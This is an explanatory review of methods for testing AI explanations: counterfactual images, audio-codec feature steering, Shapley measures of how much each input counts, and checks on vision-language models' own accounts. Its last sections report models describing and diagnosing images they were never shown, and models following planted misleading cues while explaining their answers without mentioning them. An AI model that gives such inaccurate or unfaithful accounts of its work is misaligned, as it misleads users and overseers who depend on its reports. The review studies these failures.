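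A tester can also make the suspected change on its own. For the eyeliner, they could photograph the same people with and without it, or paint it onto real photographs and change nothing else. If the prediction rises by 0.20 in the StylEx images but by only 0.02 in these, something else in the generated images probably caused most of the rise. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) takes similar precautions when testing vision-language models. Before using an edited image, the system checks that the edit stayed in the intended place and produced the intended content.

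### Trying the image on a second classifier

The classifier being explained may also have quirks that a search can exploit to change its prediction without meaningfully changing the image. To detect this, Bender and colleagues trained a second classifier, starting from different random weights, to imitate the original. They checked how many of the images that changed the original's prediction also changed the copy's.

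Bender and colleagues compared four diffusion methods, including their own, SCE. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME guides the removal of noise with the classifier's gradients, and FastDiME speeds this up by estimating the clean image in one step. ACE starts with a change that fools the classifier and uses a diffusion model to make that change more meaningful. They tested all four on a classifier of smiling faces. In the corner of its training pictures, they had planted a tag, which often appeared with one of the labels. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

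| Method | Flipped the classifier | Of those, also flipped the copy | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |

DiME looks almost as good as SCE in the first column, but most of its flips seem to depend on the exact weights of one classifier. The comparison gives SCE an advantage, though, because SCE searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained in a similar way to the copy used in the test. When a vision transformer replaced the original classifier, only 63.9 per cent of SCE's flips carried over, compared with 54.6 per cent of ACE's.

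*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same kind of check. It also argues that nearby realistic images should receive the new label, and that the change should follow the main direction in which the classifier separates the classes. Neither property can be measured directly in images with thousands of pixels, so the paper uses substitutes such as the second classifier.

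A copy of the original classifier can't reveal which features the generator tends to change together. If the original uses skin texture, a good copy will too, and both predictions will flip when the generator changes the skin along with the eyeliner. A classifier trained independently on the real labels tests whether the new image resembles the target class. Its prediction may not flip when the original has learned a shortcut, even if the counterfactual shows that shortcut correctly. In the planted tag example, the prediction of an independent classifier trained without tags should stay the same when the tag changes.

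### Separating colour from shape

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, from stained slices of bowel tumours. A system called MoPaDi altered images towards and away from this label. As the alterations grew stronger, the predictions of three other classifiers, each using a different pretrained image model, shifted in the intended direction.

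But many of the images also changed colour, apparently because hospitals stain tissue differently. To find out whether the classifier was responding to the stain, the researchers made two hybrids of each pair. One had the original tissue with the counterfactual's stain, and the other had the counterfactual's tissue with the original stain. They then divided the change in score with the Shapley rule:

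φ(stain) = ½ [ s(stain only) − s(original) + s(both) − s(tissue only) ]

Suppose the scores are −4 for the original, −3 with only the stain changed, 3 with only the tissue changed and 5 with both changed. The stain gets ½(1 + 2) = 1.5 and the tissue gets ½(7 + 8) = 7.5, which add up to the full change of 9.

Changing images towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9 across 108 patients. The tissue's shape and structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and the stain for 1.1. (Medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole.) The colour change was conspicuous but had a fairly small effect. Stain-transfer software can't separate colour from tissue perfectly, so the split is approximate.

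This is a stronger test than the agreement of the other three classifiers, because it measures how the classifier being explained responds to each kind of change. The test could go further by restoring one altered gland or group of cells at a time. But MoPaDi's classifier works on features from the generator's own encoder, so a hospital couldn't directly apply the system to a classifier bought elsewhere. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

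### Using counterfactuals to repair a model

If a counterfactual correctly shows a shortcut, it should help someone remove it. Bender and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who knew the right answers, looked at the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data. After retraining, they measured the share of errors that had disappeared on images without the misleading pattern:

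gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

Going from 70 to 85 per cent accuracy, for example, removes half of the errors. For the smile classifier with the planted tag, the gain was 69.6 per cent with SCE, 37.8 with ACE, 8.25 with FastDiME and 3.0 with DiME. On tissue images where the diagnosis could be guessed from the hospital, SCE's lead was much smaller, at 22.0 per cent against 16.3 for FastDiME. These gains are probably optimistic, because a real user wouldn't know all the right answers and might misread the pictures. But the measure has the advantage that attractive pictures don't raise a method's score unless they help to correct the model.

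### Features in audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a series of vectors, and its decoder turns them back into a waveform. Many systems that generate speech or music use codecs. Because the codec includes a decoder, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors into features, raise or lower some of those features, and listen to the result.

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) did this with the compressed representations used by three audio systems. They trained simple linear classifiers on about 31 hours of music to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the features. They measured timbre by the sound's average frequency, weighted by energy, which is a rough measure of brightness.

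| Property | Number of categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% |
| Loudness | 20 | 17–63% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17–46% |

For loudness, the codec EnCodec reached 56 to 63 per cent, while the other two systems reached at most 49 per cent. Pitch was the easiest property to read even though it had the most categories.

The classifier's weights for a category, such as the note C5, can also be used to change the sound. Paek and colleagues multiplied these weights by a strength α, added them to the features and decoded the result. In their example, a chord from a Bach-style chorale, larger values of α changed the chosen property more and left the others largely unchanged. Because the weights span many features, this doesn't show that any single feature represents C5. One example also can't show how often the method works.

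They then followed 500 pieces as the music generator DiffRhythm built each one in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. This could mean the generator fixes the notes before refining the sound. However, the linear classifiers were much less accurate for timbre and loudness than for pitch, and their errors may explain part of the apparent delay.

### Changing a speaker's age, gender and accent

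Speech codecs also preserve clues about the speaker. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how four codecs store accents. They tried to tell North American from British speakers using either the strengths of the active features or only the list of which features were active. In one setting, the F1 score for the codec Mimi fell by 8.1 points with only the list and by 38.9 with only the strengths. For the codec DAC, the drops were 9.8 and 5.0. Switching features on or off may therefore suit Mimi, while adjusting their strength may suit DAC.

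That study only classified accents. In September, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up with the same main title, in which they changed the features of five codecs and decoded the result into speech. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they chose 30 features that were active more often in one group and 30 that were active more often in the other. They set the target group's features to +α and the original group's to −α, but only where those features were already active. Even α = 0 has an effect, because it switches the chosen features off.

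Gender was the easiest to change. Turning off the female features sharply lowered a separate classifier's probability that a woman's voice was female for all five codecs, and the probability approached zero at higher strengths. Steering men's voices toward female raised that probability close to 1 at α = 20 for three codecs, but had less effect for DAC and EnCodec.

Making older speakers sound younger worked for every codec, while the reverse was less reliable. With SpeechTokenizer, the predicted age of young adults rose to 52, but with EnCodec it never rose above the starting level. Shifting between British and North American accents worked in both directions. Changing a North American accent to a South Asian one worked less well than the reverse. For several codecs and traits, raising α eventually stopped helping or undid part of the change.

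The researchers also changed randomly chosen features in Mimi, which had smaller effects on all three traits. This supports their selection method for Mimi, but they didn't repeat the control on the other codecs. Their method selected features using labelled recordings from the same test set that they then altered, so it is less certain how well the selection would work for new speakers.

The changes generally made the words harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe and lowered an automatic score for sound quality, so the features evidently encoded more than age, gender or accent. The selection method may contribute to this problem. It scores each feature by dividing the difference in how often the feature is active by a total that includes a large constant, 100 times the median. For a typical feature, this constant makes up most of the total, so the method favours features that are active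 often, and these may also help to represent the words.

Compression alone can change the apparent speaker. EnCodec raised the average predicted age of young adults from 27.8 to 36.7 before any features were changed. A fair comparison should therefore start from the unsteered output of the codec and sparse autoencoder, as it did in this study, rather than the original recording. The study evaluated the results using classifiers, not listeners, and a gender classifier may respond mostly to pitch. Shifting only the pitch of the original recordings would help test whether the "female" features represent anything beyond pitch.

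### When to use a generated example

A generated example is most useful when the model relies on a property that a heatmap can't isolate. Exposure, staining and accent affect a whole image or recording, so there may be no particular region to highlight. The viewer or listener can instead compare the original with a generated version in which that property has been changed.

A heatmap is usually better for questions about location. A single run can produce one, while each retinal counterfactual took a little over a minute, not counting the time to train the generator. StylEx also works best on standardised images, such as X-rays, and works poorly when backgrounds and poses vary. A generator trained on images without surgical staples probably can't draw them, even if the classifier relies on them, but a heatmap can still highlight them.

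A counterfactual should come with the original, an unedited copy from the same generator, and the model's score for all three. Suppose the scores for "low haemoglobin" are 0.30 for the original photograph, 0.45 for the unedited copy and 0.55 for the counterfactual, which adds eyeliner. Passing the photograph through the generator accounts for 0.15 of the 0.25 rise, and the edit accounts for 0.10.

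## Measuring how much each type of input counted

Many models take several types of input at once. A hospital model may use a chest X-ray and a doctor's note, and a call centre's model may use a recording and its transcript. People often explain such a model one input at a time, for example with a heatmap on the X-ray and highlighted words in the note. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between 2020 and early 2024. Most of the explanations in those studies relied on attention weights, which often miss how the inputs affect one another.

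*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A model receives an X-ray and a note and reports pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. The model relied on the words "common cold" in the note and ignored the X-ray. But a separate heatmap highlights the lungs, and a separate text method highlights words such as "fatigue" and "common cold". Both explanations look sensible, and together they wrongly suggest that the model combined the two sources.

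The heatmap can mislead in this way even if it contains no error. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is the brightest, so an X-ray that changed the output by 0.001 can look as important as a note that changed it by 0.6. Running the model again, leaving out one input at a time, would reveal the difference. If the pneumonia score is 0.91 with both inputs, 0.90 without the X-ray and 0.15 without the note, the X-ray contributed very little.

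### A sarcastic remark

Measuring each input's contribution still isn't enough when the inputs work together. For example, a model might have to score how negative a remark is when a customer says "great service" in a sour voice.

| Input available | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Transcript only | 0.1 |
| Voice only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

When each modality is treated as a single unit, the Shapley rule averages its contribution over the two orders in which the transcript and voice can be added. The transcript adds −0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The voice adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

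Anyone who saw only these two values would probably think that the words and the voice each sounded fairly negative. But the words alone lowered the score. The interaction measures what the inputs do together beyond their separate effects:

v(both) − v(text) − v(voice) + v(neither) = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7

This equals the entire rise, because the separate effects of −0.1 and +0.1 cancel, so the model was responding to the combination of kind words and a sour voice.

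Another model might score the same as before with neither input or both, but 0.45 with the transcript alone and 0.65 with the voice alone. Its Shapley values would again be 0.25 and 0.45, yet its interaction would be zero. An explanation therefore needs to include the interaction or all four scores. A negative interaction means the inputs overlap or conflict. For example, if either input alone gave a score of 0.9, the interaction would be −0.7.

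*Lluna* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values and pairwise interactions for whole modalities, and finds that which modality contributes most depends on the task. Audio contributed most on SIMS and text on MOSI, both of which are sentiment datasets.

### Interactions between patches and words

The same subtraction works for one image patch and one word. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates it for every such pair, averaging over random selections of the other patches and words. This produces a separate heatmap for each word, with positive values where the word and the patch reinforce each other and negative values where they conflict or overlap.

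In one example, a model had to name the colour of a bottle top in a refrigerator. The top was white, but the model answered "orange". The map showed strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower in the refrigerator, which Wang and Wang see as the cause of the error.

However, the paper describes the explained score as the predicted answer's in one place and the correct answer's in another. These scores differ when the model answers wrongly. If the map explains "orange", the researchers' account makes sense. If it explains "white", the same positive values mean that the colourful objects supported the correct answer. The label of any such map should include the answer it explains.

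### MM-SHAP

Before Shapley methods became common, researchers usually removed or swapped one type of input and measured how much accuracy fell. These tests gave conflicting results on whether models relied more on text or on images. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argued that accuracy was the wrong measure. If a model misreads a picture and answers wrongly, the answer may still be wrong without the picture, so accuracy doesn't change even though the model used the picture. Similarly, a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will probably still reject it when the picture is missing.

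MM-SHAP uses the model's output instead, whether or not the answer is correct. It estimates a Shapley value φ for every word and image patch, ignores the signs and adds up each type:

Φ_text = Σ |φ| over the words
Φ_image = Σ |φ| over the patches
text share = Φ_text / (Φ_text + Φ_image)

Suppose two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1, and two image patches have values of 0.2 and −0.2. Ignoring the signs, each pair totals 0.4, so the text share is 50 per cent even though the patches cancel out. If a single larger patch covered both areas and their effects added up, its value would be zero and the text share would be 100 per cent. The share depends on how finely the explainer divides each input. Parcalabescu and Frank matched the number of patches to the length of the text, which usually gave 16 patches. This makes comparisons fairer, but the share still depends on how the inputs are divided.

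They tested models from 2019 to 2021 on captions, some of which had an altered phrase. The average text share was 50.7 per cent for CLIP, 41.9 per cent for LXMERT and between 56.0 and 62.4 per cent for four versions of ALBEF. At the time, this was evidence against the view that all such models relied mainly on the same type of input. The share also varied with the task. For LXMERT, it was 35.5 per cent when ordinary captions matched their pictures and 62.8 per cent when they didn't.

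### Models that write their answers

A model that writes a sentence produces many output tokens, and each has its own set of Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to such models in a paper published at a 2025 conference. For input unit j and output token t, they calculate

r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σᵢ |φ(i, t)|

and average r over the output tokens. They then ignore the signs and calculate the shares as before. The division stops one output token with large values from dominating. But because the averaging comes first, a patch with +0.3 for one word and −0.3 for the next ends up with zero, although it affected both.

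They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 samples per dataset. On questions about photographs, the text shares were 85, 87, 89 and 97 per cent. When the models explained their answers, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower, so the image counted for more in the explanations than in the answers.

The newest of these models, mPLUG-Owl3, almost certainly used the pictures despite its high text share. It correctly judged 95 per cent of captions about whether something was present, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The text share is probably high because the model needs the words to know what the task is, so masking them changes the output whatever the picture shows.

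Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, found a similar pattern with sound. They silenced short segments of the recording and masked words in multiple-choice questions. Unlike in the image study, they ignored the sign of each effect before adding up the effects across output tokens, so effects on different tokens couldn't cancel.

| Model | Accuracy | Audio share |
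|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 23% |
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 50% |

Qwen-Audio, the model with the smaller audio share, was more accurate and also seemed to use the right part of the recording. In one example, the evidence for the word "bell" in its answer was concentrated where the bell rang, and other questions about single sounds gave similar results. MU-LLaMA's scores were spread across the recording. Morais and Fuentes found only 13 questions suitable for this check, so the result is only suggestive. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the recordings instead, its audio share rose to about 73 per cent, so the share depends on the task as well as the model.

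### Unique, shared and combined information

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, use the model's internal vectors instead of masking its inputs. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They then divide the information that the text and image give about the output into four parts:

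I(text, image; output) = R + U_text + U_image + S

R is shared information, which either input could supply. Each U is information unique to one input, and S is information available only from both inputs together.

The same division works for text and voice. Suppose a detector reports sarcasm whenever the words and the voice disagree, and all four combinations of kind or unkind words and voice are equally common. Either one alone leaves the answer at 50:50, but together they determine it, so S is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If the words and voice always agreed and the output reported whether they were kind or unkind, R would be 1 bit instead.

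This division could distinguish cases that MM-SHAP combines. But the final contribution score uses only the unique parts:

C_text = U_text / (U_text + U_image)

For the sarcasm detector, this is zero divided by zero. The exact score is also undefined in one of the paper's own checks, in which the output was the sum of two independent random numbers from the same distribution. Both numbers relate to the output in exactly the same way, so under the paper's definition neither has unique information. Amit and colleagues took the resulting score of about 50:50 as confirmation of the method, but it probably comes from approximation errors.

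On questions about photographs, four models had text scores between 54 and 61 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 scored 59 per cent. That score can't be compared with the 87 per cent text share measured with MM-SHAP for BakLLaVA, which has the same basic design but a different language model, because the two percentages measure different things.

Further results raise doubts about the score. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's contribution only from 57.4 to 52.3 per cent. The text's score may be high because the text vectors had already absorbed information from the image. The paper's discussion says that the filler increased reliance on text, but its table shows a decrease. The printed examples also don't follow the formula. For the question "Is it overcast?", the unique parts are 0.35 for text and 0.86 for the image, which should give the text 29 per cent, but the paper gives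 57. The four-part division is useful, but these percentages aren't yet reliable enough for an audit.

### Does the image change the text-only answer?

Someone checking a vision-language model may not need a general share. They may only want to know whether the model would have given the same answer without looking. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure this with signed Shapley values. They compare the model's answer probabilities p_S, when only the inputs in S are available, with its probabilities p_text for the text alone:

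v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and p_∅ is the result with neither input. A positive v means the inputs moved the model towards its text-only answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue banana and the question is "Is the banana yellow?". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 with neither input, 0.9 with the question alone, 0.2 with the picture alone and 0.3 with both. These give v = 0.37 for the question, −0.78 for the picture and −0.43 for both. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.36 for the question and −0.79 for the picture. The question moved the model towards "yes", and the picture moved it away more strongly. MM-SHAP would not show this difference in direction.

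The full score, called LPB, works with individual words and groups of image patches. It is the average pull of the words minus a credit for the image. The credit is large only when the image pulls the model away from its text-only answer. Estimating LPB with ordinary Shapley sampling took 1,500 runs and 23 seconds per question. A small network trained to predict the Shapley values took 0.13 seconds, and its scores correlated with the sampled ones at about 0.99.

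The researchers tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96 per cent for the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15 per cent for the tenth with the highest. The test's design partly explains this gap. Each question has only two options and the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that stays close to that answer is nearly always wrong. On two sets of more ordinary questions, LPB was much worse at identifying the errors of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance).

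Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also point out that a high score can be appropriate. For example, a model can identify the colour people associate with stop signs without a picture. LPB is therefore most useful when the answer depends on the picture.

### There is no neutral picture

Calculating a Shapley value for a whole picture or recording requires the model's output with that input missing. Substituting a blank picture still gives the model evidence. If the question is "Is there a dog?", a black picture is a good reason to answer "no". A silent recording is equally good evidence that no alarm is sounding.

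Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured this effect on 100 questions about whether an object was present. They removed the whole image in six ways and measured how far each result was from a run that had never included an image. A perfect removal would give a distance of zero. The last column shows the average LPB when the model answered the original question wrongly.

| Replacement | Distance from the text-only run | Average LPB for wrong answers |
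|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Average image vector | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| Padding vector | 1.45 | +0.03 |
| Black picture | 2.72 | −0.15 |
| Blurred picture | 3.14 | +0.14 |
| Grey picture | 3.27 | −0.03 |

Attention masking, which blocks the image tokens inside the model, came closest. The other replacements still ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.947. But the average score was positive with some replacements and negative with others. Ranking answers by LPB for further checking is therefore reasonable, but a fixed cut-off such as zero won't work for every replacement.

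Attention masking requires access to the model's internals. For a closed model, the tester can leave out the image if the system allows it, or substitute several real images and average the results. Substituting other patients' X-rays instead measures how much this X-ray mattered compared with theirs, and the result depends on how many of those patients had pneumonia. For sound, Morais and Fuentes mention white noise and an average of neighbouring segments as alternatives to silence, and say that the best choice is still an open problem.

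### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on separate explanations for models with several types of input, and proposes three requirements for joint explanations. All three can be tested to some extent today, although the formulas don't always match the written requirements.

**Influence.** In words, removing one type of input should show how the explanation of another changes. In the sarcasm example, the transcript's effect is −0.1 without the voice and +0.6 with it. The difference is 0.7, which is the interaction. An explainer can measure this today by recalculating the word scores after removing the voice. The formal requirement is different:

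ΔEₘ ≥ αₘ Δfₘ − βₘ

Here Δfₘ is the change in the model's output after removing input type m, and ΔEₘ is the change in the explanation of that same input. αₘ and βₘ are constants that the paper doesn't fix, and a large enough βₘ would let almost any explanation pass. The formula also sets only a lower limit. If removing the X-ray has no effect on the output, an explanation that gives the X-ray great importance can still pass, even though Agarwal wants to rule this out.

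**Joint faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of an input should preserve the output, and removing them should change it:

|f(x) − f(x_keep)| ≤ ε_keep
|f(x) − f(x_remove)| ≥ ε_remove

This requirement is the easiest to test, because the test resembles the deletion and insertion tests for heatmaps. But the formulas alter only one type of input at a time, so a correct explanation can fail the test when two inputs contain the same evidence, such as a shadow on the X-ray and the word "cough". The tester should also remove both highlighted parts together.

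An explanation should be **stable**, meaning that a small change to one input should cause only a small change in the explanation of that input and of the others. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a dog left the caption the same but made the concept "memes" score higher than "puppy". A tester can measure stability on a sample of inputs, but can't check every possible change. A small change to text is also hard to define, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning. Stability isn't enough on its own, because an explanation that stays the same for every input is perfectly stable but useless.

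Agarwal is right that separate maps can't show how inputs combine, but they can still show where the evidence is once the four scores show that an input mattered. The paper's claim that circuit methods don't yet transfer to such models is partly out of date, since researchers have traced circuits in Gemma 3.

### A large share can come from the wrong evidence

A pneumonia model that used only the X-ray would have an image share of 100 per cent, whether it relied on the lungs or on a pen mark.

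An input can also have a large effect because it causes errors. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) calculates Shapley values for accuracy by corrupting video, audio and text in different combinations. In one set of tests, Gemini 2.0 had values of 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, so clean audio lowered its accuracy. The benchmark reports no percentages when a value is negative. If it ignored the signs, as MM-SHAP does, audio would get 43 per cent of the total and look like a major source of evidence.

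To find out whether a model uses an image correctly, the tester has to change the relevant content and leave the rest alone. For the X-ray, the tester could remove the shadow on the lung but keep the pen mark, then remove the mark but keep the shadow. The note should stay the same during this comparison. The tester should then repeat the comparison without the note, because a strong clue in the text may hide the effect of the image.

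## Checking a model's own account of what it saw or heard

Vision-language and audio-language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easy to read, but someone still has to check whether they describe the image or sound accurately and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Accurate and faithful statements

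Researchers use the word "faithful" for two different properties. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) calls a reasoning step faithful if it describes the picture correctly, while Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it matches what drove the model's answer. "Accurate" is a better word for the first property, which leaves "faithful" for the second.

Suppose the bird-watching app labels four photographs "robin" and each time adds "because it has a red breast".

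| What the photograph shows | What drove the answer | Accurate? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin with a red breast | The red breast | Yes | Yes |
| A robin with a red breast, on a garden fence | The fence | Yes | No |
| A sparrow behind a red leaf | The leaf, which the model took for a red breast | No | Yes |
| A robin from behind, with its breast hidden | The user's question, "Is this the robin again?" | No | No |

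Anyone looking at the photographs can see that the statement is wrong for the sparrow and the robin photographed from behind. The robin on the fence is harder to check, because everything the app wrote about it is true. Only changing the photograph, such as by recolouring the breast or removing the fence, would show that the explanation is unfaithful.

An inaccurate explanation can still be useful. A developer can learn from the sparrow example that the model mistakes leaves for feathers. Checking the label doesn't replace testing the explanation for accuracy and faithfulness, since "robin" is correct for three of the photographs but the explanation is both accurate and faithful for only one.

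### Withholding the picture

The simplest test is to ask about a picture without supplying one. A model that relies on pictures should notice that it is missing.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images they did not supply, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. They counted an answer as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With extra instructions like those benchmark testers often use, most models did it 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

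The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any images, 200 times for each kind. Diseases were more common in its answers than normal findings and refusals combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a user of such a system may therefore get a diagnosis instead of an error message.

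To find out what this means for benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

for four models and six benchmarks. The averages were 70 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 456 of 1,042 questions about microscope images without seeing any, which is 43.8 per cent. With the images it reached 61.5 per cent, so its mirage score is 71 per cent.

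The mirage score is not adjusted for guessing. The microscopy questions have up to five options, so random answers would be right about 20 per cent of the time. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its score to 57 per cent. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scored 70 per cent with images and guessed at random without them would also have a mirage score of 71 per cent.

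The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro also conflict. According to the text, every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But by the counts from a later experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 per cent on the microscopy questions without images and 68.8 per cent with them, so the gain of 36.7 points was larger than its accuracy without images. Its mirage score would then be 47 per cent on these questions and 49 per cent on a set of medical questions.

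Even with these corrections, the models correctly answered many questions that were meant to require looking at a picture. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it could not see, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

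To find questions that models can answer from text alone, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without comment. They think the model uses additional hidden patterns when it proceeds as if it had an image. It may also answer more cautiously when told to guess. Either way, a designer who relies on the guessing instruction will miss some of these questions.

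The researchers' method, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. In three benchmarks, only 23 to 26 per cent of the questions remained, and the models' ranking changed in two. With images provided, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, probably because the method keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. B-Clean can help compare a fixed group of models, but the accuracy it gives doesn't measure how well each model interprets images.

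### What models do when they have the picture

A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. Suppose a model is asked which side a patient's pacemaker is on. Without an X-ray, it may answer "left" because most pacemakers are on the left. If it also answers "left" with the X-ray, the answer could come from the image, from that general knowledge or from both. Testing it on an X-ray with the pacemaker on the right would help distinguish these possibilities. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

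Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in the internal activity of models that did have the image. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image mirage-like if the model gave the same answer both times, in similar words. They labelled it not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out the remaining cases.

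They also had a language model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like response and another didn't, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. They trained linear classifiers on these pairs to recognise mirage-like responses from the model's internal activity.

On balanced test sets, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right 65 to 75 per cent of the time for the small model Ovis2.5 and 57 to 72 per cent for the larger Qwen3-VL. A classifier given only the words of the responses did worse in every comparison, but sometimes by only 1 to 3 points. This is some evidence of a signal beyond the wording, strongest on a set of radiology questions.

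Another version of the classifier, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, was right up to 97 per cent of the time. But the labels also came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and similar responses are likely to go with similar activity. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier had found a mechanism behind mirages.

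The labels are also uncertain. A model that answers "no fracture" both with and without an X-ray may still have examined the X-ray and correctly found no fracture. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their results correlational.

They suggest that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of something that isn't in the image and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they calculate

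PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The average for Ovis2.5 was 1.20 on a benchmark of college-level questions, where the question text made the correct answer much more likely, and −0.41 on the radiology questions, where the text made it less likely. About 98 per cent of the mirage-like responses on the radiology set were to questions that another model judged a person could not answer without the image. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was using imagined visual content on that set.

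That is possible, but the model could also have been giving the usual answer for that type of scan. A better test would be to change the suspected internal representation and check whether the answer changes, which Ben-Levi and colleagues leave to future work. If they are right, removing textual clues from training data would fix only some mirages.

Newer models may be better at noticing a missing image, although Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than an older one. The test requires no access to a model's internals, so anyone can repeat it on the model they plan to use. It should use the exact instructions the model will run with, since these had a large effect on the results.

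### Planting a misleading cue

To test whether a model reports what influenced it when the picture is present, a tester can add a cue with a known effect and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Withholding the picture can't test this.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures of coloured shapes to check models' accounts of what they saw. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly identified an eight-sided shape as purple. The researchers then added marks to the picture indicating that the answer was "red", without changing the shape's colour. The model now answered "red" and explained its answer as though it had seen a red shape, without mentioning the marks. A misleading hint in the text had the same effect.

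They compared the marks alone with the marks and the text hint together on the same 50 pictures, all of which the model had answered correctly without cues:

| Response | Marks only | Marks and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue without mentioning any | 40 | 6 |
| Didn't follow the cue but mentioned one | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't follow the cue or mention any | 3 | 1 |

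With the text hint added, the model chose the endorsed wrong answer in 98 per cent of cases instead of 88. But the share of cases in which it did so silently fell from 80 to 12 per cent. The silent share can be written as

silent errors = errors × (1 − share of errors that mention a cue)

With the marks alone, the silent share is 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80. With both cues, it is 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12. The silent share can therefore fall without the answers improving, if the model mentions the cues more often. Someone who tracked only silent errors would have concluded that the model had become more reliable.

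A model can mention a cue and still follow it, for example by writing "the hint suggests red" and then choosing red. When both cues were present, the newer Qwen3.5 mentioned at least one of them in all 48 eligible cases, but it followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in the other 24. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the mention whether the model had followed the cues, but could still learn that there was a hint and check the answer.

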